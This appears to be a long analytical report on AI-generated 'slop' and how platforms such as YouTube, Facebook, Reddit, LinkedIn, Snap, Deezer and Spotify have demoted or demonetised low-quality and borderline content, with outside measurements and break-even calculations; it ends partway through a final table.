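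The journal *Organization Science* received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than in the same period two years earlier. Its editors scored the abstracts with an AI-text detector from the company Pangram. They rejected about 70% of the papers with the highest AI scores without sending them to reviewers, compared with 44% of those with the lowest scores. This suggests the AI-heavy papers were worse on average. The editors accept that smaller backlogs or rising productivity could explain part of the increase in submissions.

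Estimates for offices are much less firm. BetterUp, a coaching company, and a Stanford laboratory surveyed 1,150 American desk workers in September 2025. About 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve. The survey led to a claim that workslop costs a company of 10,000 people $9 million a year. HaystackID notes that the total comes to $9 million only if the monthly cost of $186 per employee is applied to just the 4,000 who would have received workslop. Applying it to all 10,000 gives about $22.3 million.

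### A model of information pollution

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect that cheaper AI will leave society worse off. Its model has producers, consumers and a single dominant platform. Producers can make high-quality content, which is accurate and takes expertise, or low-quality content, which may mislead people and is easy to automate. Both require a mix of AI and skilled labour.

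When AI becomes cheaper, the cost of making low-quality content falls faster than the cost of making high-quality content. AI can readily replace people in low-quality work. In high-quality work it helps people but is a poor substitute for them, so producers still have to pay their wages.

In Zhang and Zhang's model, a platform first decides how strictly to moderate and how much to promote each kind of content. Producers then decide what to make. Consumers see an unreliable sign of quality, which they can spend time or effort checking. More low-quality content makes the sign less reliable. Consumers who check also help others but aren't rewarded for it, so too few check. Zhang and Zhang conclude that cheaper AI leads to more low-quality content and lower total welfare, which they call the "paradox of AI progress".

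They also ran a simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers. It tracked what they call pollution density, which is essentially the exposure share of low-quality content:

pollution density = views of low-quality content ÷ views of all content

The density was 0.57 when AI cost 1.4 units and 0.95 when it cost 0.6 units. The cost of AI had a much weaker effect on welfare, with a correlation of only 0.167.

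Much of the result follows from how the model defines its terms. It assumes that low-quality content harms people, so it cannot account for a dull but accurate pollen report or the small audience that Kommers and colleagues think AI can serve. It also assumes that AI remains a poor substitute for people in high-quality work. If AI could do most of that work, good content would also become much cheaper, and the paradox might disappear. Finally, the model assumes that the platform profits from promoting low-quality content. That may be true of some video feeds, but Deezer has chosen to do the opposite.

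The simulation cannot test these assumptions because it is built on them. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that they did not estimate its parameters from real data. The model is more useful for identifying what to check on a real platform, such as whether AI is reducing the cost of producing bad content faster than that of producing good content.

The simulation also shows the risk of relying on exposure share alone. Its model treats low-quality content as always harmful, yet the scenario with the highest welfare of the six, a combination of policies, reduced pollution density only from 0.774 to 0.753. Welfare in that scenario was 2.3% above the baseline. The policy that reduced density the most, to 0.596, produced less welfare.

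### When to act and when to do nothing

A company could combine these measurements as follows. The periods and thresholds are illustrative, and a small volunteer project would need a simpler version.

1. Name the people who bear the harm, such as volunteers reading reports or viewers who cannot get rid of a genre. Set aside anything that existing rules already cover, along with openly political work. On Deezer, this step would remove most streams of AI music, because they are fraudulent.
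2. Measure exposure every month for six months, as a share of genuine views. Count the views that people chose separately from those that a recommendation system supplied. A platform that already demotes the content should leave a small random group of users with unaltered feeds, to learn what would happen otherwise.
3. Where people have to review everything, measure the hours they spend for each useful item. A few weeks of data should be enough, since volunteers may give up before a six-month study ends.
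4. Compare human producers in the affected category with similar producers elsewhere, from a year before the AI content arrived to a year after. For example, The French Whisperer's loss of views would mean more if history channels had declined much further than science channels. Record gains as well, such as new producers and viewers who keep coming back.

Doing nothing would be reasonable if the content received less than 1% of genuine views in unaltered feeds, its share was not growing, review queues were no worse, and human producers had done about as well as the comparison group. It would also be reasonable at a much higher share of views if people were seeking the content out and it was not harming anyone else, as could be true of a very popular podcast of pollen reports.

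A sharp rise in the hours reviewers spend on each useful report would justify acting at once, even if the public never saw the reports. If the evidence is mixed, a company can start by testing an easily reversed measure on part of its service and comparing the results with the rest. A company that decides to do nothing also needs to set a date to measure again, because AI use can grow quickly. On Deezer, AI-generated music grew from about 10% to 44% of uploads in 15 months.

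## What demoting borderline content has achieved

Platforms were demoting posts and videos that they disliked but allowed long before AI slop. They usually targeted borderline content, which comes close to breaking a platform's rules, such as a video promoting a fake cure for a serious illness. Some demotion systems have run for years, and outsiders have measured a few of them. These systems are the best available guide to how demotion might affect mass-produced AI content, although companies designed them for a different problem.

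### Why stricter rules do not remove the incentive

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, explained the reasoning for demoting borderline content in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, a November 2018 note that the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) later released with its own emails. Facebook's research suggested that people engage with a post more as it gets closer to what the rules prohibit, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Nearly nude photos and offensive posts that fell just short of hate speech got more engagement than average.

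Producers therefore have a reason to get as close to the line as they can. Zuckerberg argued that stricter rules would not change this, because engagement rose near the line wherever Facebook drew it. If the company banned the most revealing photos it allowed, the next most revealing would then be closest to the line and get the extra engagement. His remedy was to show posts to fewer people the closer they came to the line, so that approaching it would no longer increase engagement.

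The penalty has to be larger than the advantage it cancels:

total engagement = people shown the post × engagement per person

If a post near the line gets twice as much engagement per person as an ordinary one, Facebook has to cut that post's audience by more than half before the producer does better with the ordinary post. Zuckerberg gave no figures for the advantage. In *Do Not Recommend?*, a study of demotion, Microsoft researcher Gillespie (2022) points out that the curves in Zuckerberg's note "look mathematical, but are not", and doubts that demand rises near every line. YouTube executive Neal Mohan has denied that extreme content gets more engagement, according to *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020). If Zuckerberg is wrong about the curve, demotion could still reduce how many people see borderline content, but it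 would do less to change what producers make.

### From written guidelines to a ranking penalty

YouTube described its method in December 2019, in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*. Outside raters judge videos using public guidelines. Each video gets up to nine opinions, and some subjects require qualified experts, such as doctors for videos about medical treatments. YouTube uses the raters' consensus to train a classifier, software that estimates how likely a video is to be borderline. The classifier checks hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day, and YouTube recommends flagged videos less often.

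Facebook seems to have taken a simpler approach by reusing the classifiers that find content to remove. Gillespie explains that Facebook removes posts with very high scores, and leaves up posts that score a little lower but shows them to fewer people.

The penalty can be mild or severe. YouTube's system first gathers a few hundred videos that might suit a viewer, then ranks them. If it leaves a borderline video out of the first group, the viewer won't find it however far they scroll. If it only ranks the video lower, someone whose viewing history closely matches it may still see it near the top. A platform can also apply either penalty only to some viewers, for example by age or region.

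### YouTube's 70% reduction

In January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend borderline videos and harmful misinformation less often, giving flat-earth videos and false claims about the September 11 attacks as examples. That December, it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they did not subscribe to. The figure compares a 28-day average from September and October with the level in January. YouTube had made more than 30 changes in between.

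This measurement leaves out viewing by subscribers and by people who searched for a video or followed a link from another site. There was no comparison group, and YouTube held all the data. YouTube also used its own systems to classify videos as borderline, so if producers learned to avoid detection, the reported watch time would fall even if people watched as much borderline content as before.

Faddoul and colleagues tested the claim from outside YouTube. One of them, Guillaume Chaslot, had worked at the company and publicly criticised its recommendations. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos that YouTube suggested watching next. They collected over 8 million recommendations. They used a classifier to estimate from each video's title, description, transcript and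 comments whether it promoted a conspiracy theory. In a test against human judgement, 78% of the videos the classifier flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial videos.

Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of these recommendations at their peak in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% in June 2019. Faddoul and colleagues call this mostly consistent with YouTube's claim. But the improvement was smaller when they gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, which reach more people. On this weighted measure, the share of conspiracy videos rose again after May 2019 and ended up only 40% lower than when YouTube announced its policy.

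The 70% and 40% figures could both be right. YouTube counted watch time up to October 2019, while the audit counted recommendations up to February 2020. Conspiracy videos are also only part of what YouTube calls borderline. The audit used no logged-in accounts, so it missed the personal recommendations that someone who likes conspiracy videos would get. Neither figure shows how much of the fall YouTube caused. Both measurements start shortly after a surge in conspiracy videos, and some of that surge might have faded anyway.

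The penalty seems to have worked mainly on particular channels. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 dropped to under 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from under 0.5% to 25% of a smaller total. Most of the five mixed legitimate videos with conspiratorial ones. YouTube was also much more thorough on subjects in the news. The audit found no recommendations for conspiracy videos about the coronavirus, although the site had many. It still found plenty for videos about aliens, prophecies and secret world government.

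### Facebook's penalties for repeat offenders

Facebook said that a story lost 80% of its reach once fact-checkers marked it as false (White, 2018, *Debunked Fake News Still Being Shared Despite Facebook's Promises*). A page, group or website that repeatedly shared false stories also lost reach on everything else it posted. A Facebook employee told a journalist that two false stories in 90 days could trigger this penalty. In 2021, Facebook extended the penalty to individual users (*Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation*).

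The best outside evidence is *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites*. The researchers could not see how many people viewed a post, so they counted likes, shares and comments. They compared the same groups and websites in and out of periods when the penalty should have applied:

- In groups whose administrators had posted Facebook's penalty notice, engagement per post fell by a median of 16%. These groups chose to complain in public and may not be typical.
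- In 138 groups that the researchers identified from fact-checkers' records, it was 31% lower.
- For websites, engagement per article was 41% lower in one set of 275 and 47% lower in another set of 168.

An earlier study by Théro and Vincent found a temporary drop of about 50% for pages. Facebook had more complete records of who had broken the rule than the researchers did, so these estimates probably understate the penalty's effect while it lasted.

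The effect is hard to find over a longer period. Total engagement with the offending groups showed no trend during 2021. Engagement with the offending websites fell from mid-2020, but it fell in the same way on Twitter, which had no partnership with fact-checkers. One possible reason is that the penalties were temporary. If a group spends a quarter of the year under a 31% penalty, it loses only about 8% of its annual engagement, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

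The penalised groups also changed little. The median group fell from 14.4 posts a day to 11.9, which could be due to chance, and about 10% of its links still led to unreliable websites. An administrator could cancel a strike by deleting the offending post. Rappler reported that Emmanuel Vincent, who worked on both studies, said groups spreading misinformation on a massive scale "really know what they are doing" and that 90 days was far too short a period to judge them on. The researchers suggested counting offences over longer periods and treating a deleted post as half a strike.

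Facebook's policy against vaccine misinformation may have had similarly short-lived results. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers find evidence Facebook policy to prevent vaccine misinformation* describes a study in which anti-vaccine content fell at first and then recovered.

### What happened when demotion failed

In October 2021, Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, the main stream of posts that users see. The demotion system had stopped working properly, and posts from accounts that had repeatedly shared misinformation were getting extra distribution. Views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on a leaked internal report, says the engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then kept returning until they fixed the fault on March 11,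 2022.

This was an accidental experiment, since Facebook switched off part of the treatment without meaning to. If the fault had disabled demotion completely and done nothing else, the effect of working demotion would be:

1 − 1 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 23% fewer views

That is close to the reductions in engagement that outsiders measured for groups. The fault probably did not disable demotion completely, so the effect of demotion was probably larger. But the 30% is a peak, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, said there had been five episodes with "small, temporary increases" and no meaningful long-term effect.

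The episode also shows the risk of relying on a measure that users can't observe. The software error dated from 2019, and Facebook knew about the problem for months before the public did.

### Reddit's quarantines

Reddit demotes whole communities by quarantining them. A quarantined community's posts disappear from search results, recommendations and the general feed, and visitors have to click through a warning to enter. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied the two largest cases. Reddit quarantined the anti-feminist forum r/TheRedPill in September 2018 and r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, in June 2019.

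Researchers studying Reddit's quarantines of r/TheRedPill and r/The_Donald projected each forum's earlier trend past the quarantine date and compared it with what happened over the next six months. The number of newcomers posting was 79.5% lower than projected in r/TheRedPill and 58% lower in r/The_Donald. To check whether Reddit as a whole was shrinking, they repeated the calculation for 100 other forums that members of each community used. The two quarantined forums lost significantly more newcomers than those forums did.

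The comparison forums also lost newcomers, by an average of 41% in one set and 32% in the other. The paper mistakenly attaches both figures to r/The_Donald, so it is unclear which set each figure describes. Depending on the match, newcomers fell by roughly 65–70% at r/TheRedPill and 29–39% at r/The_Donald, relative to the comparison forums. Chandrasekharan and colleagues think the quarantines probably discouraged activity in the comparison forums too. If so, these adjusted figures are too low.

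Existing members changed much less. Posting fell by about half in r/TheRedPill and rose slightly in r/The_Donald, though by no more than expected from the comparison forums. The use of misogynistic and racist words stayed the same in both, even though Reddit had told r/TheRedPill's moderators that it would end the quarantine if misogyny declined for a sustained period.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues found no significant rise in the communities' posting on other websites. In November 2019, a moderator of r/The_Donald asked members to bookmark an outside site, apparently in case of a ban, which came the following June. The number of newcomers had fallen significantly before that request. The study cannot separate the effect of the warning screen from that of hiding the posts, and its findings on two political forums may not apply to quarantines in general. A later study of r/The_Donald, *Make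 Reddit Great Again* (2022), still called quarantines "almost completely unexplored".

### Google's rule on scaled content

Google Search had long prohibited automatically generating pages in bulk to manipulate its rankings. By 2024 it was often unclear whether a person or a program had written a page. In *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024), Google announced a rule against producing content at scale to boost its search ranking, "whether automation, humans or a combination are involved". The rule covers, for example, pages that appear to answer popular questions but don't. Google also changed its ranking system to favour pages that seemed useful over pages that seemed designed for search engines.

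Google expected these changes and its work since 2022 to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. In April 2024 it reported a 45% reduction. Google did not explain how it identified such content or what share of results it made up before and after, and the figure combines two years of work, so it is weak evidence of the new rule's effect. Graphite later found a gap between AI's share of new articles and its share of Google's results, which suggests that Google filters out a good deal. But search engines already favoured established pages before 2024, so the new rule may not explain the gap.

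| System | Quantity counted | Change | Comparison | Source of data | Where producers or audiences went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, company figure | US watch time from recommendations of channels without a subscription | −70% | January 2019 | YouTube | No figures |
| YouTube, outside audit | Conspiracy videos' share of recommendations, weighted by popularity | −40% | When YouTube announced the policy | Logged-out recommendations | Other channels gained |
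| Facebook, repeat offenders | Engagement per post or article | −16% to −47% | Same groups and sites without the penalty | Facebook's public tool and a commercial database | Groups kept posting on Facebook |
| Facebook, ranking fault | Views of repeat offenders' posts | Up to +30% | Normal operation | Leaked Facebook report | No figures |
| Reddit quarantines | Newcomers posting | −79.5% and −58% | Earlier trend, and 100 other forums for each | Public posts | No significant rise on other sites |
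| Google Search | Low-quality, unoriginal results | −45% | No stated baseline | Google | No figures |

Reddit's results are the most convincing, because the researchers had complete public records and a large comparison group. The results also suggest that demotion keeps content away from people who aren't looking for it but does little to stop people who seek it out. That would help the Reddit users who complained of clicking "not interested" on AI slop hundreds of times.

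### A penalty that people cannot see

Gillespie argues that demotion is very hard to contest because users can tell when a post has been removed, but when it is demoted they notice only that fewer people saw it. They have no normal audience to compare with, since a post's reach depends on who saw it first, what else was competing for attention and what was in the news. As of 2022, platforms did not report how much they demoted, and only Facebook had spelled out its rules. Sex workers who suspected that platforms were hiding their posts had to gather the evidence themselves.

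Platforms benefit from this obscurity. Employees told Gillespie privately that demotion carried less political risk than removal, because conservative politicians and commentators complained loudly when platforms removed their posts. Gillespie adds that a platform can still earn money from people who seek out the demoted material.

Demotion can be almost as harsh as removal. *Recognizing and responding to shadow bans*, from the Reynolds Journalism Institute, reports that the internet policy analyst Monica Horten found one Facebook restriction cut the reach of British pages by 93 to 99%, which she considered little different from unpublishing them. When YouTube announced its policy, it stressed that demoted videos would stay on the site and that their subscribers could still find them. That is a fair defence only if the penalty is mild.

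Mistaken demotions are also more likely to go uncorrected. Zuckerberg admitted in his note that, for some kinds of content, Facebook's reviewers made the wrong decision more than one time in ten. The company was building an appeals process in response, but people can appeal a demotion only if they know about it. Demotion probably involves more errors than removal, because platforms use it when they are less sure.

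Notifying people is feasible, and European Union law now requires it for many demotions. Facebook already told the administrators of penalised groups, which is how researchers found some of them. It also told them that deleting the false post would help to restore the group's reach, which showed them how to evade the penalty. Facebook officials told The Verge that this risk made them reluctant to explain more. Their concern is reasonable when the person notified sets out to deceive. But a creator whom a classifier has wrongly flagged cannot get the mistake corrected without being notified, so for penalties on a whole account, notice seems worthwhile even if it helps some people evade them.

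### Meta's retreat

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* highlighted a passage near the bottom of the announcement, in which Meta executive Joel Kaplan wrote that the company was demoting too much content merely because its systems predicted a violation. He said it was dropping most of these demotions and would require greater confidence before making the rest. Facebook's penalties for repeat offenders had depended on fact-checkers' verdicts, so they could no longer be applied in the United States once the partnerships ended.

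EFF, a digital-rights group critical of automated moderation, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had led to many mistakes, citing a report that the company had heavily restricted LGBTQ+ content. EFF hoped Meta would apply the looser rules to everyone's speech, not only to speech about contested American politics.

YouTube has kept its system, which it extended in 2021 to every country where it operates. In mid-2025 it still aimed to keep borderline videos from channels viewers don't subscribe to below 0.5% of views. Some platforms, including Deezer, have also begun to demote content because it is AI-made. These measures are mostly voluntary, and companies can reverse them quickly, as Meta did.

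### Applying the model to AI floods

A platform could reuse most of this process for slop by writing guidelines, paying people to rate videos, training a classifier on the ratings and penalising whatever it flags. But raters would find slop harder to judge. Most can recognise a flat-earth video, which comes close to breaking a rule against harmful misinformation, whereas Adavia Davis's documentaries about medieval life don't come close to breaking any rule. Raters could judge quality instead, but the copy-editors whom Shaib and colleagues studied barely agreed on which articles were slop, and a classifier trained on ratings like theirs would reflect that disagreement.

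Zuckerberg's argument about incentives applies only partly to slop. It concerns producers who gain by choosing more provocative material, and a penalty on such material makes tamer posts more rewarding. Producers of slop gain mostly from low costs. Inception Point's podcast episodes get about 69 downloads each and need 20 listeners to turn a profit. If each download is one listener, a 45% cut, similar to the drop in websites' engagement under Facebook's penalty, would leave 38. The average episode would lose money only if demotion removed more than 71% of its audience, and the company could respond to a smaller cut by making more episodes. Excluding the episodes from recommendations entirely would be more likely to work, but it would do more damage to anyone excluded by mistake.

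If a platform penalizes individual accounts, others can replace them, as happened to some extent with conspiracy channels on YouTube. Slop accounts are probably easier to replace, given how quickly copycats followed Davis.

Demoting slop could also cost a platform much more than demoting borderline content did. YouTube said that borderline content accounted for a fraction of 1% of viewing in the United States, so it gave up little by recommending less of it. AI-generated videos made up 21% of the Shorts in Kapwing's test. Not all of those were slop, but a penalty on even half of them would affect far more creators and advertising income.

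Some existing rules apply to content regardless of how close it comes to being prohibited. Facebook's published list of what it demotes included unoriginal or repurposed content, along with posts that attracted a surge of engagement only on Facebook. Google's rule is the nearest precedent, because it depends on how much someone publishes, why they publish it, and whether the pages have any value. Google can often infer the purpose when a page repeats a popular search query without answering it. Inferring purpose would be harder for a video platform, because nearly everyone who uploads a video hopes the recommendation system will promote it.

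## Limiting the reach and income of mass-produced AI content

In 2025 and 2026, several platforms introduced rules aimed at mass-produced AI content. Under most of these rules, platforms leave the content online but show it to fewer people or refuse to pay for it, which reduces the incentive to produce it. Producers can make up for a smaller audience by uploading more, but extra uploads don't help if they earn nothing per view.

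### Smaller audiences

LinkedIn added a "seems like AI slop" button to its posts on July 30, 2026. It uses the reports to train the software that recognises such posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting 'AI slop' after previously encouraging it* (2026). In August, LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, wrote that members had used the button more than a million times. He added that members were experiencing "40% less views on what we classify as AI slop" than a few weeks before, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn says its AI slop button is working*.

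That 40% fall is in total views, so some of it may have come from people posting less slop rather than from each post reaching fewer people. When LinkedIn launched the reporting tool, it also removed its "enhance your post" button, which rewrote members' drafts with AI. It had already reduced the reach of posts that use common AI phrasing. Srinivasan's figure combines the effects of these changes with anything else that changed over the summer, and he described no comparison group.

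LinkedIn measured the fall with its own classifier, as YouTube did for borderline videos, so some of the fall may only mean that writers had learned to avoid detection. LinkedIn was also retraining the classifier at the time. If the classifier has become better at recognising slop, the real fall could be larger than 40%.

TechSpot points out that LinkedIn has not said whether the total volume of AI content is falling. An outside count would help. In July, the detection company Pangram found that more than 40% of LinkedIn's longer posts were entirely AI-generated (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*). Repeating that analysis would show whether the mix of posts had changed.

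LinkedIn is more open with authors than Facebook and YouTube were when they demoted borderline content. It now tells authors when other members have reported one of their posts as slop. But LinkedIn says it uses "many signals" to decide how widely to show a post, so authors still can't tell whether the reports reduced their audience.

Snap went further, announcing in *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (July 31, 2026) that it would no longer recommend any wholly AI-generated videos on Spotlight, Snapchat's feed of short public videos. People can still upload them, and The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight* explains that an account's followers can still see what it posts. Snap conceded that no detection system is perfect. It did not say how many videos the rule affects or how much less often people now see them.

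Deezer's exclusion of AI tracks from recommendations has the longest record, but producers have kept uploading them. The table combines Deezer's figures from LexisNexis, Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*, and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*.

| Month | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of uploads | Share of streams |
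|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | About 0.5% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | About a third | Not given |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |

Much of the increase in streams was fraud. In September 2025 Deezer estimated that up to 70% of plays of AI tracks were fraudulent, which would leave genuine listening at about 0.15% of all streams. By the earlier calculation, that share was 0.15% to 0.45% in April 2026. It may therefore have stayed level or as much as tripled, while daily uploads grew two and a half times.

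Deezer's exclusion of AI-generated tracks from recommendations seems to have kept their audience small without discouraging producers. This is weak evidence about whether exclusion could discourage them, because Deezer had only 9.7 million subscribers and a musician can release the same track on many services at once. People who commit streaming fraud also don't need recommendations, since they arrange the plays themselves.

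### Smaller payments

YouTube relies mainly on payment. In July 2026 it rewrote the guidance for its "inauthentic content" rule, a year after giving the rule that name. YouTube now describes three kinds of content that cannot earn money through its Partner Program, which shares advertising and subscription income with creators:

- Generic or repetitive content, such as videos that put the same characters in the same situation over and over with the same outcome.
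- Unsatisfying or off-putting content, such as a series of animals in exaggerated danger, or unrelated AI clips joined together to shock people.
- AI personas that pose as human experts on sensitive topics, such as an AI "doctor" who offers diagnoses.

The Indian channel Bandar Apna Dost seems to fit the description of repetitive content. Its more than 500 videos of a realistic monkey in human situations had 2.07 billion views, and The Decoder notes that many were variations on the same scenarios. Kapwing estimated the channel's income at $4.25 million a year.

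In June 2026, YouTube still told creators that a channel could earn money if the average viewer could clearly tell its videos apart. The new guidance omits that assurance and says the videos should also offer "creative, educational, or other value". A YouTube spokesperson nevertheless said that "our rules around content monetization have not changed", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026).

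Under the older wording, Adavia Davis could have argued that a documentary about medieval peasants plainly differs from one about Roman soldiers. A reviewer can now ask whether either has any value. This makes the rule harder to evade by changing the subject of each video, but reviewers will probably disagree about value, as the copy-editors did about which articles were slop.

YouTube also applies the rule to videos made by people. Channels built on staged animal rescues can lose their income whether or not AI made the videos, according to The Desk (2026). Reviewers can't check every video, so they may look at a channel's main theme, its most viewed and newest videos, and the videos that account for most of its watch time. YouTube has not published how many channels have lost income under the rule, or what their owners did next.

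Spotify's main published result is the number of tracks it has removed. Rogelberg reports that Spotify removed 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs in 12 months, and compares this with an estimated 100 million tracks on the service. The comparison makes the problem look very large, but it doesn't show how many people heard the deleted tracks or how many of the tracks were AI-generated. Some may be copies of human recordings, which anyone can upload.

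Spotify has also launched a spam filter, which it calls an "AI protection". Weedon and colleagues observe that the company's public messages focus mainly on uploaders' behavior and less on the quality of the songs. That approach avoids arguments about taste, but it would catch someone who uploads the same song under 50 titles more easily than someone who uploads 50 different but forgettable songs.

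Deezer refuses to pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. AI music can still earn royalties from other streams, so if an AI track had 1,000 plays and 850 were fraudulent, Deezer would pay for the other 150. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, has said that paying for AI music at a different rate would require a "massive change".

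Snapchat loosened its payment rules in April 2026. It deleted a clause that had barred "formulaic or unoriginal template-based content" from earning money, along with the only mention of AI tools among its grounds for disqualification. Duong (2026), in *Snapchat lowers its standards for monetising content*, concludes that this makes it possible for creators to be paid for AI-generated work. Three months after the change, Snap stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos. A creator might now be allowed to earn money from such a video but struggle to reach anyone beyond their existing followers.

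*Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X, formerly Twitter, has a narrower rule that limits income from AI-generated deepfakes. The rule deals with deception more than volume.

### Channels that disappeared from YouTube

The most concrete sign of enforcement on YouTube comes from Kapwing, a seller of video-editing tools that had earlier listed the 100 AI slop channels with the most subscribers. By January 2026, 11 of those channels no longer existed and five had no videos left, according to Net Influencer. Together, the 16 channels had had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. They included two of the five largest, one of them Cuentos Facinantes, a Spanish-language channel that published crude videos based on the cartoon Dragon Ball.

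Kapwing estimated the 16 channels' combined income at about $9.8 million a year. It used the midpoint of estimates from Social Blade, which bases them on public view counts, so the true figure could be very different. That is about 8% of the $117 million a year that Kapwing estimated slop channels earned. Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* reports that Kapwing counted at least 18 channels, and adds that several other slop producers were still among the 50 most-viewed channels in the world.

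These losses are not good evidence about the payment rule, because a channel that only loses its advertising income stays online. YouTube may have removed some of these 16 for spam or copyright violations, and some owners may have deleted their own work, perhaps because it no longer paid. The count also doesn't include any new channels the same people opened.

Other producers kept publishing, including a coordinated network described in DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026). The network covered Russia's war in Ukraine with synthetic presenters, invented headlines and scripts written by language models. On January 2, 2026, almost six months after YouTube renamed its payment rule, one of its channels claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. The post shows that the rule had not stopped such networks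 from publishing, but not whether YouTube was still paying them. Many of the two billion views may also predate the rule.

### How many views a video needs

A producer who lives on advertising needs enough views to recover the cost of each video:

views needed to break even = 1,000 × cost per video ÷ income per 1,000 views

A producer's income depends heavily on where viewers live. Weedon and colleagues report that advertisers on YouTube pay about $1 per 1,000 views in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States. YouTube pays creators 55% of the income from long videos, so a producer would receive roughly $0.55 per 1,000 views in Pakistan and $3.30 in the United States.

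By Davis's figures for monthly income and daily views, his network earned $0.67 to $1.00 per 1,000 views. This is well below the American rate, presumably because many views carried no advertisement or came from countries where advertising is cheaper. The table applies these rates to one of his $60 documentaries and to a hypothetical video that costs $1.

| Audience | Producer's income per 1,000 views | Views to recover $60 | Views to recover $1 |
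|---|---|---|---|
| United States, at $6 | $3.30 | 18,000 | 300 |
| Pakistan, at $1 | $0.55 | 109,000 | 1,800 |
| Davis's network | $0.67–$1.00 | 60,000–90,000 | 1,000–1,500 |

A video needs six times as many Pakistani viewers as American ones to earn the same amount. This is why people in poorer countries make videos for Americans and Western Europeans, often by copying one another's methods. Platforms exclude some countries from their payment schemes, and producers there advise each other to use a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, to open accounts that appear to be in Europe or North America.

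The teenager in Burkina Faso earned €7 from his fake coup video, or about €0.0006 per 1,000 views, far less than any of these rates. But his page passed 279,000 followers, helped by President Macron's public complaint about the video, and he began selling lessons in making AI videos at 7,000 CFA francs (roughly €10) an hour. He told the news agency AFP that at least five clients had contacted him within a week.

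He therefore earned more from a single lesson than from 12 million views. He seems to have planned for this, since the AI presenter in one of his earlier fake bulletins advertised his WhatsApp number. If Facebook had stopped paying him, he would have lost €7 and kept his customers. Showing the video to fewer people early on would have hurt his business much more.

### Uploading more to make up for lost views

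Demotion leaves a producer with a way to recover. For someone who lives on advertising:

income = number of uploads × views per upload × income per view

If a platform cuts the views of each upload by 40%, the producer needs about 1.67 times as many uploads (1 ÷ 0.6) to earn the same income. Someone who used to post 100 videos a month would have to post 167. People would then watch as much of this producer's work as before, and the platform would have 67 more videos a month to store and check.

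LinkedIn's 40% doesn't fit directly into this formula because it describes total views and already includes any extra posts people made in response. Most LinkedIn authors also want clients, jobs or attention more than advertising income. The calculation applies better to a video site or music service that pays by the view.

Production costs limit how far producers can offset a cut in revenue by making more videos. Suppose a video costs $60 to make and used to earn $200, for a profit of $140. After a 40% cut it earns $120 and the profit falls to $60, so the producer needs 2.33 times as many videos to make the same profit. If the video used to earn only $90, it now earns $54 and loses money. But a video that costs $1 and used to earn $3 still makes an 80-cent profit. A moderate cut therefore tends to drive out producers who spend more on each video and leave the cheapest ones in business, which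 is a poor result if spending more makes the videos better.

It is uncertain whether producers would upload more. Someone who needs a certain monthly income and can automate the extra work might well. A business that already publishes as much as it profitably can has less reason to expand when each video earns less. Facebook's penalised groups did not post more after losing reach, though most weren't paid per view. Uploads to Deezer rose, but they probably would have risen anyway as music generators improved.

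Producers cannot make up for demonetisation by uploading more, because 1,000 uploads that earn nothing bring in no more than 100. But this applies only to channels that the platform catches in time. If YouTube demonetised four in ten of a producer's channels before they earned anything, average income per channel would fall by 40%, and the producer could compensate by running 1.67 times as many channels. YouTube forbids people to open new channels to get around a suspension. It can also withhold money it has not yet paid out, which helps when it catches a channel late.

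YouTube has announced a change that would make it harder to earn money from Shorts spread across many channels. From February 1, 2027, a channel will need 10 million Shorts views over 90 days to share in the income from them, according to *New opportunities to earn and changes to the YouTube Partner Program*. A producer with 20 million views split evenly across ten channels would get no share of this income, but would still be paid if all the views were on one channel. New channels will also face higher entry requirements.

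YouTube presents this as a way to reward active creators, not as a measure against slop. It requires no judgement about quality, but it will also end payments to many people who make Shorts by hand for a small audience, while the largest slop channels should qualify easily.

Demonetisation does little for viewers at first. A platform can keep recommending videos it no longer pays for, so people see fewer of them only if producers stop making them. Producers who earn money from lessons, sponsors or their own websites may have no reason to stop. It therefore makes sense to end payments to channels that depend on advertising, and to reduce the reach of accounts that use free videos to find customers. Many producers earn money both ways, and a platform would need both measures against them.

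### Company figures and outside evidence

| Measure | Published result | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
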